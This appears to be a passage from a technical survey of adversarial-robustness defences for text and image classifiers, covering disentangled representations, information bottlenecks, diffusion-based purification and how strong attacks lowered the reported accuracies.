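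DTRL's advantage over DisenIB is hard to interpret because DTRL trained on examples from the attacks used in the test and DisenIB did not. Zhao and Mao conclude that adversarial examples contain more non-robust features than ordinary text does. That may be true, but it concerns the training data and provides little evidence about decoders. One could test the decoder's effect by training DisenIB on the augmented data or by adding a decoder to DTRL. The ablation table also lists the discriminator as removed in the DisenIB row, although DisenIB's objective requires one. If that label is accurate, the text version had no mechanism for keeping its codes separate.

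The comparison also does not test a VAE, because DisenIB's objective has no penalty for departing from a prior, although its encoder is noisy. A recurrent decoder might also learn to ignore S, much as in posterior collapse, and Zhao and Mao do not report how much information S contained.

*Disentangled Generation with Information Bottleneck for Few-Shot Learning* (2022) argues that DisenIB's discriminator requires complicated resampling of the data and that the adversarial training rarely reaches the equilibrium the theory assumes. Its own model optimises the separation directly on ordinary batches. The criticism also applies to DTRL, which takes its discriminator from DisenIB, so DTRL's instability with small batches is to be expected.

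The paper reports no training times for DTRL, DisenIB or any other method. It gives only the hardware, a single Tesla V100 graphics processor, and the numbers of epochs and steps. The only direct comparison is in the limitations section, where Zhao and Mao write that generating adversarial examples takes longer than learning by self-reconstruction, as DisenIB does. Because of time limits, they attacked only half of the SNLI training set. The paper therefore gives no evidence that a decoder would have required too much computation, and its own method has a slow step that a decoder would avoid.

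### Attacks that DTRL had not trained on

Zhao and Mao also ran four attacks that they had not used in training. Three of them replace words with synonyms. IGA finds the synonyms using the same kind of word embeddings as TextFooler, PWWS uses the dictionary WordNet, and PSO uses HowNet, another lexical database. The fourth attack, TextBugger, mixes character changes with word replacements. The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT, then for DTRL.

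| Attack | MR | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 8.6 → 27.5 | 12.1 → 13.9 | 0.8 → 5.5 |
| PWWS | 9.3 → 24.6 | 12.3 → 20.3 | 1.3 → 6.2 |
| TextBugger | 24.4 → 26.6 | 28.2 → 30.0 | 2.5 → 7.8 |
| PSO | 5.8 → 7.7 | 7.9 → 9.7 | 6.3 → 7.9 |

DTRL did better in every case, but often only slightly. Against PSO on MR, it gained 1.9 points, or about 19 reviews in a thousand. On SST-2, three of the four gains were 1.8 points, compared with 23.1 points against DeepWordBug and 13.4 against TextFooler, so most of DTRL's protection there was specific to the attacks it had trained on.

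Similarity between attacks doesn't fully predict the results. IGA's synonyms resemble TextFooler's, which could explain DTRL's large gain against IGA on MR, but DTRL made almost no gain against it on SST-2. TextBugger combines the two kinds of change that DTRL was trained on, yet DTRL barely improved on BERT against it on either dataset.

Zhao and Mao tested only BERT and DTRL on these four attacks. Testing DisenIB too would have allowed a fairer comparison with DTRL, since neither method had trained on the attacks.

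### Compressing the code without splitting it

Other defences for text use the information bottleneck with a single code, so they need neither a decoder nor a second code for the discarded information.

VIBERT, the simplest of them, was designed to stop BERT from overfitting when fine-tuned on only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, rather than to defend against attacks. *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2021) applies Alemi and colleagues' variational bottleneck to BERT's sentence vector. This increased training time by 3.77% on a small data set.

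The bottleneck removed misleading cues. In SNLI, the second sentence of a pair is often enough to predict the answer, because of its writers' habits. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues froze their encoders and trained a new classifier to predict the answer from that sentence alone. On held-out data, it reached 53.7% accuracy with BERT's vectors and 36.7% with VIBERT's, compared with 33% by chance.

This did not carry over to attacks. In Zhao and Mao's tests on MR, VIBERT scored 13.6% under DeepWordBug, slightly below plain BERT, and 5.0% under TextFooler, slightly above it. A bottleneck can drop a cue that duplicates a better one, but it keeps a word that the prediction needs, even if an attacker can easily replace that word.

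Boxin Wang, Shuohang Wang and colleagues (2020) designed the bottleneck in *InfoBERT* to resist attacks and applied it earlier in the network, to each word's embedding. They added a second term that trains the sentence vector to share more information with reliable words. To find these words, InfoBERT ranks every word by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its embedding. A large gradient marks a word that an attacker could exploit, and a tiny one marks a word that hardly matters, such as "the", so InfoBERT selects words in between, for example those between the 50th and 80th percentiles.

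InfoBERT's headline result needs careful interpretation because the model was tested on adversarial examples made to fool other models. Boxin Wang and colleagues generated these examples by running TextFooler against BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. On the SNLI examples made to fool BERT, plain BERT scored 0.0% and InfoBERT 36.7%. On those made to fool RoBERTa, plain BERT scored 44.9% and InfoBERT only half a point more. The large gain appeared where the examples had been tailored to the undefended model, and any model that differs from it would get some of them right. When Zhao and Mao used TextFooler to attack a smaller InfoBERT directly on SNLI, it scored 2.9%, compared with 1.7% for BERT.

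Tests on examples written by people are more favourable. On Adversarial NLI, which people wrote to defeat such models, InfoBERT raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 33.2% to 36.2% without training on any such examples. The gain is small, but it doesn't depend on a particular search algorithm.

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022), Cenyuan Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argued that InfoBERT compresses too early, because a word's meaning depends on context that the embedding layer doesn't yet contain. They therefore placed the bottleneck after BERT's last layer. This is nearly the same design as VIBERT, but the results were far better. With no limit on the number of words the attacker could change, accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler rose from 5.6% to 21.1%, compared with 9.5% for InfoBERT. Clean accuracy did not fall. On longer film reviews from IMDB,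 with changes limited to 15% of the words, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 52.2%. Adding an adversarial training method called FreeLB raised it to 64.3%.

The strength of the compression is a likely reason why two nearly identical designs differ this much. Cenyuan Zhang and colleagues set β, the weight on the compression penalty, to 0.1, while the largest value Zhao and Mao tried when tuning VIBERT was 0.01. The two programs may scale the penalty differently, so the comparison is rough, but VIBERT may have done poorly only because Zhao and Mao compressed too little. They did not include Zhang and colleagues' stronger version among their baselines, even though it had appeared earlier the same year and had the same aim of filtering out non-robust features.

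### Removing the largest direction

A defence from 2025 dispenses with labels for the discarded part as well. Yang Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, start from the vectors that a language model produces for the words of a sentence. These vectors tend to point in a common direction, especially for frequent words, and the team suspected that attackers exploit it. Their method, PuRe, finds the direction v along which a sentence's vectors are largest and subtracts that component from each of them:

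X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ

Here X is a table with one row per word. If a sentence had the three word vectors (5, 1), (5, 0) and (5, −1), then v would be (1, 0). The subtraction would remove the large component the words share and leave what distinguishes them, (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1). A form of attention without trainable parameters then combines the words into a sentence vector. Training is otherwise ordinary fine-tuning, with no adversarial examples.

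On MR, BERT's accuracy rose from 5.4% to 25.9% under TextFooler and from 13.2% to 31.6% under PWWS, with no loss on clean text. Yang Wang and colleagues do not compare PuRe with DTRL, but SST-2 and TextFooler recur across these studies, allowing a rough comparison. The studies sampled different sentences, so small differences between their results are not meaningful.

| Method | BERT under TextFooler | With the defence | Adversarial examples in training | Separate codes |
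|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisenIB, text version | 4.4% | 8.7% | no | yes |
| DTRL | 4.4% | 17.8% | yes | yes |
| Bottleneck after BERT's last layer | 5.6% | 21.1% | no | no |
| PuRe | 6.3% | 30.4% | no | no |

The two methods that do not try to disentangle features do at least as well as DTRL, without having seen the attack. This is evidence against the idea that text classifiers need an explicit split between robust and non-robust features.

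PuRe's reported accuracy under attack may be too high, though. To save time, it computes v with a randomised approximation, so its output can vary slightly between runs. With an exact calculation, accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5%. On MRPC, where the model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases, it fell from 17.2% to 3.9%, barely above the 2.3% of an undefended BERT. The exact version was also less accurate on clean MRPC sentences, so part of the difference may come from worse training. Still, Yang Wang and colleagues themselves suspect the randomness makes attacks harder to construct. Noise will sometimes mislead a search that compares candidate words one query at a time, but Tramèr and colleagues showed on images that averaging over repeated queries can undo this kind of protection.

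Subtracting the largest direction accounts for less than half of the improvement by itself. On SST-2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 10.3%, while the attention step alone raised it to 16.1% and the two together raised it to 30.4%.

PuRe was also less effective on Qwen2.5, a newer kind of model that learns by predicting the next word, as chatbots do, rather than by filling in missing words, as BERT does. Removing one direction from Qwen2.5 raised its accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1% and left its accuracy under PWWS unchanged. Removing three directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2% but lowered accuracy on clean text by 2.3 points. Yang Wang and colleagues suggest that a perturbation spreads over more directions in such models. They tested no model with more than a billion parameters.

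### Disentangled detection of AI-written text

Two codes may be more useful when the unwanted information is also labelled. A detector of AI-written text, for example, can learn the habits of the language models in its training data and then fail on text from a new one. In *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give BERT two noisy bottleneck codes, one for whether a person or a machine wrote the text and one for which model produced it. During training they disturb each code with the statistics of the other, so that the classifiers learn to tolerate leaks between the codes. In a final stage, each encoder also learns to make its code useless for the other task. As in DTRL, the codes are trained with classifiers and without a decoder.

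Pu and colleagues trained the detector on text from six families of language models and tested it on a seventh, OPT. It was 89.1% accurate, compared with 82.1% for a plain BERT detector. They then perturbed the texts and ran three of the attacks used on sentiment classifiers. They did not compare their method with DTRL.

| Change to the text | BERT, accuracy | Two-code detector, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
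| None | 82.1% | 89.1% |
| Words deleted | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| Words replaced | 66.4% | 74.5% |
| Words inserted | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Words swapped | 66.9% | 66.5% |

They report that their detector loses less accuracy than BERT when the text changes, but this is true only of deletions and replacements. For insertions and swaps, it loses about 22 points and BERT about 15. Averaged over all four changes, it loses slightly more than BERT, 17.0 points against 14.8, so its advantage is smaller on perturbed text than on the original text.

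The two-code detector did better against attacks that search for damaging changes, although it was not trained on adversarial examples from any of them. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, succeeded 46.1% of the time against BERT and 22.4% against the detector. The differences were smaller for TextFooler (61.5% and 54.5%) and PWWS (30.7% and 27.2%). Disentangling the generator's habits seems to help most against misspellings.

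Pu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, but measured accuracy only on unperturbed text. With OPT as the unseen family, splitting BERT's output into two branches raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Compressing the branches with the bottleneck added 3.4 points, disturbing the codes during training added 1.2, and the final stage added 0.8. With text from another family, FLAN-T5, the split added 1.1 points and the bottleneck added 3.2. Compression contributed more than the split in both cases. How much each part contributes under attack is unknown, and Pu and colleagues say they have not yet examined adaptive attacks.

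## From variational autoencoders to diffusion models, 2022–2026

When researchers used VAEs to defend image classifiers, the blurry reconstructions lost details that the classifier needed. Generative classifiers built on VAEs did badly on photographs even without an attack (CAMA classified 32% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly). Diffusion models produce much sharper images. From 2022, researchers used them, as they had used VAEs, to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it and to find the class under which the image is most probable. Reported robust accuracy rose sharply, but much of the gain disappeared once attackers computed their gradients properly.

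### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. In training, a clean image x is mixed with Gaussian noise ε at a random level t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first noise level to almost 0 at the last, which is usually the thousandth. A network then learns to predict ε from x_t and t. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each level.

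DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise to a suspicious image up to some level t*, runs the denoising steps back to a clean image, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs to be trained on adversarial examples. The choice of t* is a compromise, because the noise must be strong enough to remove the adversarial perturbation without erasing the subject of the picture.

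To support the method, Nie and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images never increases as the noise grows, a theorem that Chen and Lu (2025) restate in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*. But the divergence may still be large at t*. With a common noise schedule and t* = 100, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most 0.06 on that scale, so the noise hides the change in any single pixel. Across all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, however, the perturbation can have a Euclidean length of about ten standard deviations, so a network that is sensitive to changes in that direction can still respond to it.

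### Classifying with a diffusion model

If a diffusion model also receives a class label, it should predict the noise best when the label is right. Its prediction error gives a lower bound on the log-probability of the image:

log p(x|y) ≥ −E[w_t · ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²] + constant

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction and w_t is a weight for each noise level. The bound plays the same role as the ELBO in earlier generative classifiers. The Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), which Huanran Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, first adjusts the image to make it more probable under the diffusion model, a form of purification called likelihood maximisation. It then uses the bound to compare the classes, much as Schott and colleagues compared one VAE per digit.

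*CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that RDC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.85% on clean images and 75.67% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. RDC therefore largely avoided the low clean accuracy of the VAE-based classifiers. But a good generative model of photographs is not enough to make a classifier robust. In the same comparison, an earlier classifier of the same kind, the Score-Based Generative Classifier, scored 95.04% on clean images and 0.00% under all three attacks.

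### CausalDiff

DiffPure and RDC don't try to separate different kinds of information. CausalDiff does. Zhang and colleagues assume that two independent sets of factors produce an image. The first, S, determines the label and might describe a horse's eyes, ears and nose. The second, Z, covers everything else, such as the colour of the coat and the background. In symbols,

p(x, y, s, z) = p(s) · p(z) · p(y|s) · p(x|s, z)

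The hope is that an attack's effect will end up in Z, which the classifier ignores. CausalDiff trains only on ordinary images and, unlike CAMA, has no separate variable for the attacker's changes.

An encoder turns the image into codes s and z, and the diffusion model receives both while it denoises. The network multiplies its features by z and adds s to them. Zhang and colleagues chose this arrangement so that s could change the image's content while z acted more like a style control.

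Their objective, the causal information bottleneck, is to maximise

I(X; S, Z) + I(Y; S) − I(S; Z) − λ · I(X; S, Z)

The first term keeps enough information in the codes to rebuild the image, and the second makes S predict the label. The third penalises information that the two codes share, so it is the disentangling term. The fourth limits how much detail the codes retain. It is the same quantity as the first with the opposite sign, and on paper the two would merge. Zhang and colleagues keep them apart because they estimate one with a lower bound and the other with an upper bound. The loss they minimise is

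‖ε_θ(x_t, t, s, z) − ε‖² + γ · CE(y, s) + η · Î(s; z) + λ · KL(q(s, z|x) ‖ p(s, z))

with γ = λ = 0.01 and η = 0.00001. Its four parts correspond to those of the objective:

- The denoising error takes the place of a VAE's reconstruction error.
- CE is the cross-entropy of a classifier that predicts the label from s alone.
- Î estimates the shared information with the same kind of upper bound that Cheng and colleagues used for the style and content of a sentence.
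- The KL term is the VAE's usual penalty for codes that stray from a fixed prior.

CausalDiff is therefore close to a VAE with a supervised two-block code and a diffusion model as its decoder. Zhang and colleagues note that without the third term, the loss reduces to a version of the ELBO. They train first on the denoising error alone and then on all four parts of the loss. They hide the codes from the network a tenth of the time, so that it also learns to denoise without them.

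Classifying an image takes three steps:

1. **Purification.** Five gradient steps change the pixels to reduce the denoising error of the network without codes, which makes the image more probable.
2. **Inferring the codes.** The search starts from the encoder's s and z and adjusts them in ten gradient steps, so that the network denoises the purified image better when it receives them.
3. **Classification.** The classifier predicts the label from s and ignores z.

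The purification step uses only the 50 lowest noise levels. Zhang and colleagues found that clean and attacked images differ most clearly at these levels, because heavier noise hides the perturbation. DiffPure relies on this effect, but likelihood maximisation must detect a perturbation to remove it. With the same kind of diffusion model and no causal codes, restricting the noise levels raised accuracy under AutoAttack ℓ∞ from 53.32% to 74.61%.

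The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network used extra training images from a diffusion model.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack ℓ∞ | AutoAttack ℓ2 | StAdv | Mean of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% | 47.85% |
| DiffPure | 87.50% | 53.12% | 75.59% | 12.89% | 47.20% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% | 82.38% |
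| CausalDiff | 90.23% | 83.01% | 86.33% | 89.84% | 86.39% |

CausalDiff has the best score in every attack column, but the StAdv results look suspicious. This attack, which shifts pixels slightly, almost completely defeats the first two defences but lowers CausalDiff's accuracy by only 0.39 points, or two images out of 512. Without the purification step, CausalDiff's accuracy under StAdv equals its clean accuracy, 91.21%. The defence may be that robust to shifted pixels, or the gradients may have been too uninformative to guide the attack, in which case the 86.39% average is too high.

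CausalDiff's advantage was less clear on CIFAR-100. It scored 56.25% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.12% for RDC, but its clean accuracy was 15 points lower. On German traffic signs, CausalDiff reached 97.85% on clean images and 80.86% under AutoAttack ℓ∞, six points above the best adversarially trained network in the comparison.

### How much the separation contributes

Zhang and colleagues first tested the separation on artificial data. They drew s and z at random, each with eight numbers, and mixed them into a data point x with a random matrix. The label depended only on whether a weighted sum of the numbers in s was above or below its median. One model used a single code to explain both the data point and its label, and another used separate codes for s and z.

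Under a 100-step PGD attack at ε = 6.4, the two-code model was 71.8% accurate and the single-code model 61.4%. Guessing gives 50%, so separating the codes nearly doubled the margin over chance. But most of the robustness was there without separation, since an ordinary classifier had already fallen to 0% at ε = 1.2. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the answer showed the same pattern, averaging 2.14 for the ordinary classifier, 9.58 for the single-code model and 10.64 for the two-code model. The data also followed the two-code model's assumptions exactly, which real photographs won't.

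The ablations on CIFAR-10 allow a similar comparison.

| Version of CausalDiff | Clean | AutoAttack ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's codes used directly, no purification | 91.99% | 0.00% |
| Inferred codes, no purification, disentangling term off | – | 65.04% |
| Inferred codes, no purification | 91.21% | 69.14% |
| Purification and an ordinary classifier | 83.20% | 74.61% |
| Full method | 90.23% | 83.01% |

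The disentangling term adds 4.1 points, or 21 images out of 512. Zhang and colleagues could not try a much stronger penalty because the diffusion model collapsed. Inferring the codes adds 8.4 points over purification alone and recovers most of the clean accuracy that purification loses.

The first row is the most relevant to the claim that disentangling causes robustness, because that encoder went through the whole training procedure, including the disentangling term, and still had no robustness. An attacker could change whatever the encoder put into s. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the encoder models the neighbourhood of each image imprecisely, and that the search for better codes corrects this.

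Another explanation is that the search mainly hinders the attacker. It takes ten steps from the encoder's codes with a learning rate of 0.00001, so unless the gradients are very large, it ends close to where it began. Attacking the encoder alone and giving the resulting images to the full system would test this. If the images also fooled the full system, the search would be hiding the weakness rather than repairing it.

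### Evaluations with better gradients

A full gradient attack on a diffusion purifier takes a lot of memory because the attacker has to differentiate through every denoising step. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation for the gradient, but numerical errors can make that gradient inaccurate. Other teams used BPDA, a shortcut from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that treats the purifier as the identity function in the backward pass.

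Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced these methods with a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker can differentiate through this shorter process directly. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random purifications (PGD+EOT). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. GDMP uses the input image to guide denoising, ADP is an earlier method related to the diffusion purifiers, and DISCO does not use diffusion.

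| Defence | Earlier kind of attack | Lee and Kim's strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% (adjoint) | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% (BPDA) | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% (BPDA) | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% (BPDA) | 0.00% |

AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD+EOT, leaving DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD+EOT for testing diffusion purifiers, with exact gradients where memory allows. *DiffAttack*, also from 2023, adds a loss that makes the intermediate reconstructions less accurate.

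Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes in the earlier code for exact gradients as well. In some programs, for example, rounding made the noise levels in the backward pass differ slightly from those in the forward pass. They also dispute that purification moves any input back to the natural images. The network that predicts the noise is open to attack, and they prove that an attacker who follows the gradient through the purifier steers its output towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem mostly makes explicit what differentiating through the purifier involves, so their measurements are the better evidence.

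A second problem was how to count successes. DiffPure adds fresh noise every time, so the same image can be classified correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification ignores attackers who resubmit an image. If each purification of an attacked image has a 10% chance of leading to a wrong label, one test has a 10% chance of finding an error, but ten tests have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the defender takes a majority vote over ten purifications, the answer is wrong less than 1% of the time.

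Kassis and colleagues measured both. In the worst-case column below, an attack counts as successful if any purified copy is misclassified. All figures are for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255.

| Defence | Copies | Worst case | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | 10 | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| MimicDiffusion | 128 | 4.30% | 27.73% |

The worst-case figures are strict because the attack checks the copies at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error. The majority vote is a fairer measure of what a careful defender could achieve, but DiffPure still scores below the 49.0% that plain adversarial training kept under AutoAttack in the CD-VAE experiments. With correct gradients, *DiffAttack*'s extra loss gave no consistent advantage over the standard attack.

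MimicDiffusion fell furthest, from a reported 92.26%. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. This guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives to differentiate through it. The original evaluation left these out.

Kassis and colleagues then limited perceptual distance instead of pixel changes, and used smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, which random noise masks less well. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help (accuracy was 0.78%), so the weakness isn't confined to diffusion models.

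No one appears to have published an independent re-test of CausalDiff, and the main DiffBreak experiments do not include it. Zhang and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack, StAdv and BPDA with averaging, but not PGD+EOT, which Lee and Kim had found to be stronger than AutoAttack and BPDA on diffusion purifiers. They passed gradients through the whole system, but CausalDiff's first two steps are themselves gradient searches, so exact gradients would need second derivatives, as with MimicDiffusion. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their gradients included them. Until someone runs an independent re-test, 83.01% is an upper bound on CausalDiff's robustness, and the true figure is unusually uncertain.

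### Newer purifiers

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested what happens when the attacker knows which random noise the purifier will use. According to Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), one version of DiffPure kept only 16.8% accuracy in that test, which means much of its protection came from noise that attackers could not predict. They responded in *PurSAMERE* by removing the randomness from purification.

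PurSAMERE searches near the input for an image that the diffusion model can restore well after a little noise. It minimises

R(x; σ) = E‖ξ + σ · s(x + σξ)‖²

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise, σ sets its strength, and s is the score, the direction in which the probability of a noisy image rises fastest. For data with a one-dimensional standard normal distribution and σ = 0.1, R is about 0.98 at the peak of the distribution and 1.02 two standard deviations away. Minimising R therefore moves an image towards a peak, where Hoang and colleagues expect classifiers to be more reliable. The search also looks for flat regions of R, because a sharp dip may only be an error in the learned score. They fix the noise samples in advance and assume that the attacker knows them, so resubmitting an image gains nothing.

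On CIFAR-10, PurSAMERE reached 85.68% accuracy on clean images and 69.08% under a 20-step white-box attack. Searching a smaller neighbourhood raised clean accuracy to 91.18% but lowered accuracy under attack to 48.17%. However, the attack used BPDA, which can overstate robustness. Lee and Kim had measured DiffPure's accuracy at 81.45% under BPDA but only 46.84% under an attack with more accurate gradients. Removing randomness makes a defence easier to test, but PurSAMERE still needs to be tested against an attack that differentiates through its search.

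Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, use consistency distillation to make purification faster. This trains a network to jump from any point on the denoising path straight to its end, so purification takes very few steps. With ordinary distillation, the network would reconstruct the attacked image, including the attack. To prevent this, they add an adversarial perturbation to the training images at the noisy end of the path and shrink it to zero at the clean end. At test time the model also receives an edge map of the image, which helps it keep fine detail.

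DBLP scored 94.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 58.4% under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 47.7% under attack for *ADBM* (2024), another purifier trained to map attacked images to clean ones. On ImageNet, DBLP scored 75.6% under 100-step PGD at ε = 4/255 and 74.2% under 200-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Doubling ε should lower accuracy by more than 1.4 points. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the attacks' gradients passed through the purifier, and a weak attack would explain the small drop.

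Chen and Lu question whether purification needs diffusion. Diffusion models pull images towards their training data, whereas classifiers learn to cope with altered colours and other variations, so a diffusion purifier can spoil an unusual image that the classifier would have labelled correctly. Their purifier, MAEP, is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. They train it to turn attacked images back into the clean originals. On ImageNet, the mean squared error between its outputs and the originals was roughly one-eighth of DiffPure's. But their case assumes attackers who do not adapt to the purifier. DISCO was trained with the same kind of loss, and its accuracy was 0% when Lee and Kim attacked it by differentiating through it.

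Evaluations of other recent purifiers vary considerably in strength. *MANI-Pure* (2025) uses 10 PGD steps and 10 random samples, while *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) follows Lee and Kim in using 200 steps and 20 samples. *NADD* (2026) limits denoising to 38 steps so that its evaluation can use full gradients. The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of purifier. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports that one purifier from 2024 has 79.10% accuracy under AutoAttack and 48.83% under PGD.

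### Denoising hidden states instead of words

Diffusion models add Gaussian noise, which has no direct equivalent for words. Some text defences instead mask words and reconstruct them, and another applies diffusion to the label while a network processes the text. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applies diffusion to the hidden states, the vectors that a language model such as BERT computes for each piece of a text.

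DiffuseDef starts with an encoder and classifier that have already gone through adversarial training. It freezes the encoder and trains one small Transformer layer to predict Gaussian noise added to the hidden states of clean texts. To classify a new text, DiffuseDef makes ten copies of its hidden states, adds a little noise to each, removes the predicted noise in five steps, and averages the results. The classifier predicts the label from this average.

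Because DiffuseDef doesn't generate text, it avoids three of the four difficulties that text posed for VAEs. Gradients pass through every step, there is no text decoder to ignore the code, and a vector that falls in a gap can't turn into a nonsensical sentence. The fourth difficulty remains, since attackers still replace whole words and a single replacement can move the hidden states far.

The table gives accuracy in percent under three attacks on AG News (news stories sorted by topic) and IMDB (film reviews). BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest replacement words. This version of DiffuseDef builds on FreeLB++, an adversarial training method. ATINTER is a purifier that does generate words, since it rewrites the suspicious text before classifying it.

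| Method | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.2 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| ATINTER | 68.0 | 59.0 | 81.0 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 54.7 | 56.5 | 44.6 | 44.2 | 39.6 | 40.6 |
| DiffuseDef | 84.5 | 86.0 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 84.0 |

DiffuseDef gains 30 to 43 points over FreeLB++, and its clean accuracy is almost unchanged, at 94.8% on AG News and 94.4% on IMDB. Rewriting the words worked fairly well on short news stories but much less well on longer film reviews. DiffuseDef does not split its hidden states into robust and non-robust parts, so its results do not come from disentangling.

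It is unclear whether the gains in robustness come from removing the attack. The noise added at the start has a standard deviation of only 0.01, probably far too little to hide the effect of a changed word. Li and colleagues find that denoising brings the hidden states of attacked texts closer to those of the originals, and that averaging makes vulnerable words harder to identify. On AG News, TextFooler needed 877 queries per text against this method and 426 against FreeLB++. As with PuRe, some of that difficulty may come from randomness, which an attacker could reduce by averaging over repeated queries.

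## What generative models cost to train and to run

Zhao and Mao avoided generative models because they expected training on text to take too much computation. A decoder does add parameters and computation to every training step. Training can also need more memory, because penalties that keep two codes independent work poorly on small batches. Balancing the reconstruction loss against the other losses usually means training the model many times. If the defence also runs the generative model on every input, it needs extra computation after training as well. For short texts, a decoder slows each training run only moderately, and tuning adds more computation than the decoder does. For images, the largest share of the extra computation comes at inference, when the defence classifies an input.

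### A decoder for a 20-word text

Zhao and Mao gave no training times, so the figures below are estimates calculated from the sizes of the networks. They give the number of multiplications for a 20-word text, about the average length of a review in MR, assuming each word is one entry in BERT's vocabulary.

Each of BERT's 12 layers has about 7.1 million weights, and every word passes through all of them:

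12 × 7.1 million × 20 ≈ 1.7 billion

A text decoder has to give a probability to each of the 30,522 entries in the vocabulary, at each of the 20 positions. With vectors of 768 numbers, this takes

20 × 30,522 × 768 ≈ 0.47 billion

| Part | Multiplications per text | Share of the encoder's cost |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's encoder | 1.70 billion | 100% |
| DTRL's small networks | 0.002 billion | 0.1% |
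| Word-prediction layer alone | 0.47 billion | 28% |
| LSTM decoder (one layer, 768 units) with word prediction | 0.56 billion | 33% |
| Transformer decoder as large as BERT, with word prediction | 2.17 billion | 128% |

DTRL needs by far the least compute, because its extra networks process one vector per text instead of one per word. But a recurrent decoder, the kind Zhao and Mao used in the text version of DisenIB, would add only about a third to the compute for a training step at this size. A full Transformer decoder would more than double it. The backward pass grows in roughly the same proportion, so the percentages hold for training as a whole.

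Reconstruction is larger for discrete data. A decoder for CIFAR-10 outputs 3,072 numbers per image, while a decoder for 20 words outputs about 610,000 probabilities, about 200 times as many. For a batch of 64 texts, these probabilities take up about 156 megabytes at four bytes each, a small part of the 32 gigabytes on the graphics processor that Zhao and Mao used. The prediction layer needn't add 23 million new weights, since the decoder can share the table of that size that BERT already uses to look up its input words.

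Preventing posterior collapse can take more compute than the decoder if it requires the extra encoder updates that He and colleagues use, but almost none if batch normalisation is enough. None of this computation slows the finished classifier if, as in DisenIB, it predicts the label from one code without running the decoder.

### What adversarial texts cost instead

DTRL saves computation by not using a decoder, but it needs adversarial examples, which take so long to generate that Zhao and Mao released theirs for others to reuse.

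SNLI, their largest data set, has 550,000 training pairs. They attacked half of them with both DeepWordBug and TextFooler, for a total of about 550,000 attacks, which produced 505,528 adversarial examples. Each attack queries BERT many times, first roughly once per word to measure how much each word matters, and then to find damaging changes to the most important words.

Suppose an attack needs 40 queries on average. This number is an assumption, and the true one depends on the attack and the length of the text. The whole job then takes

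550,000 × 40 = 22 million forward passes

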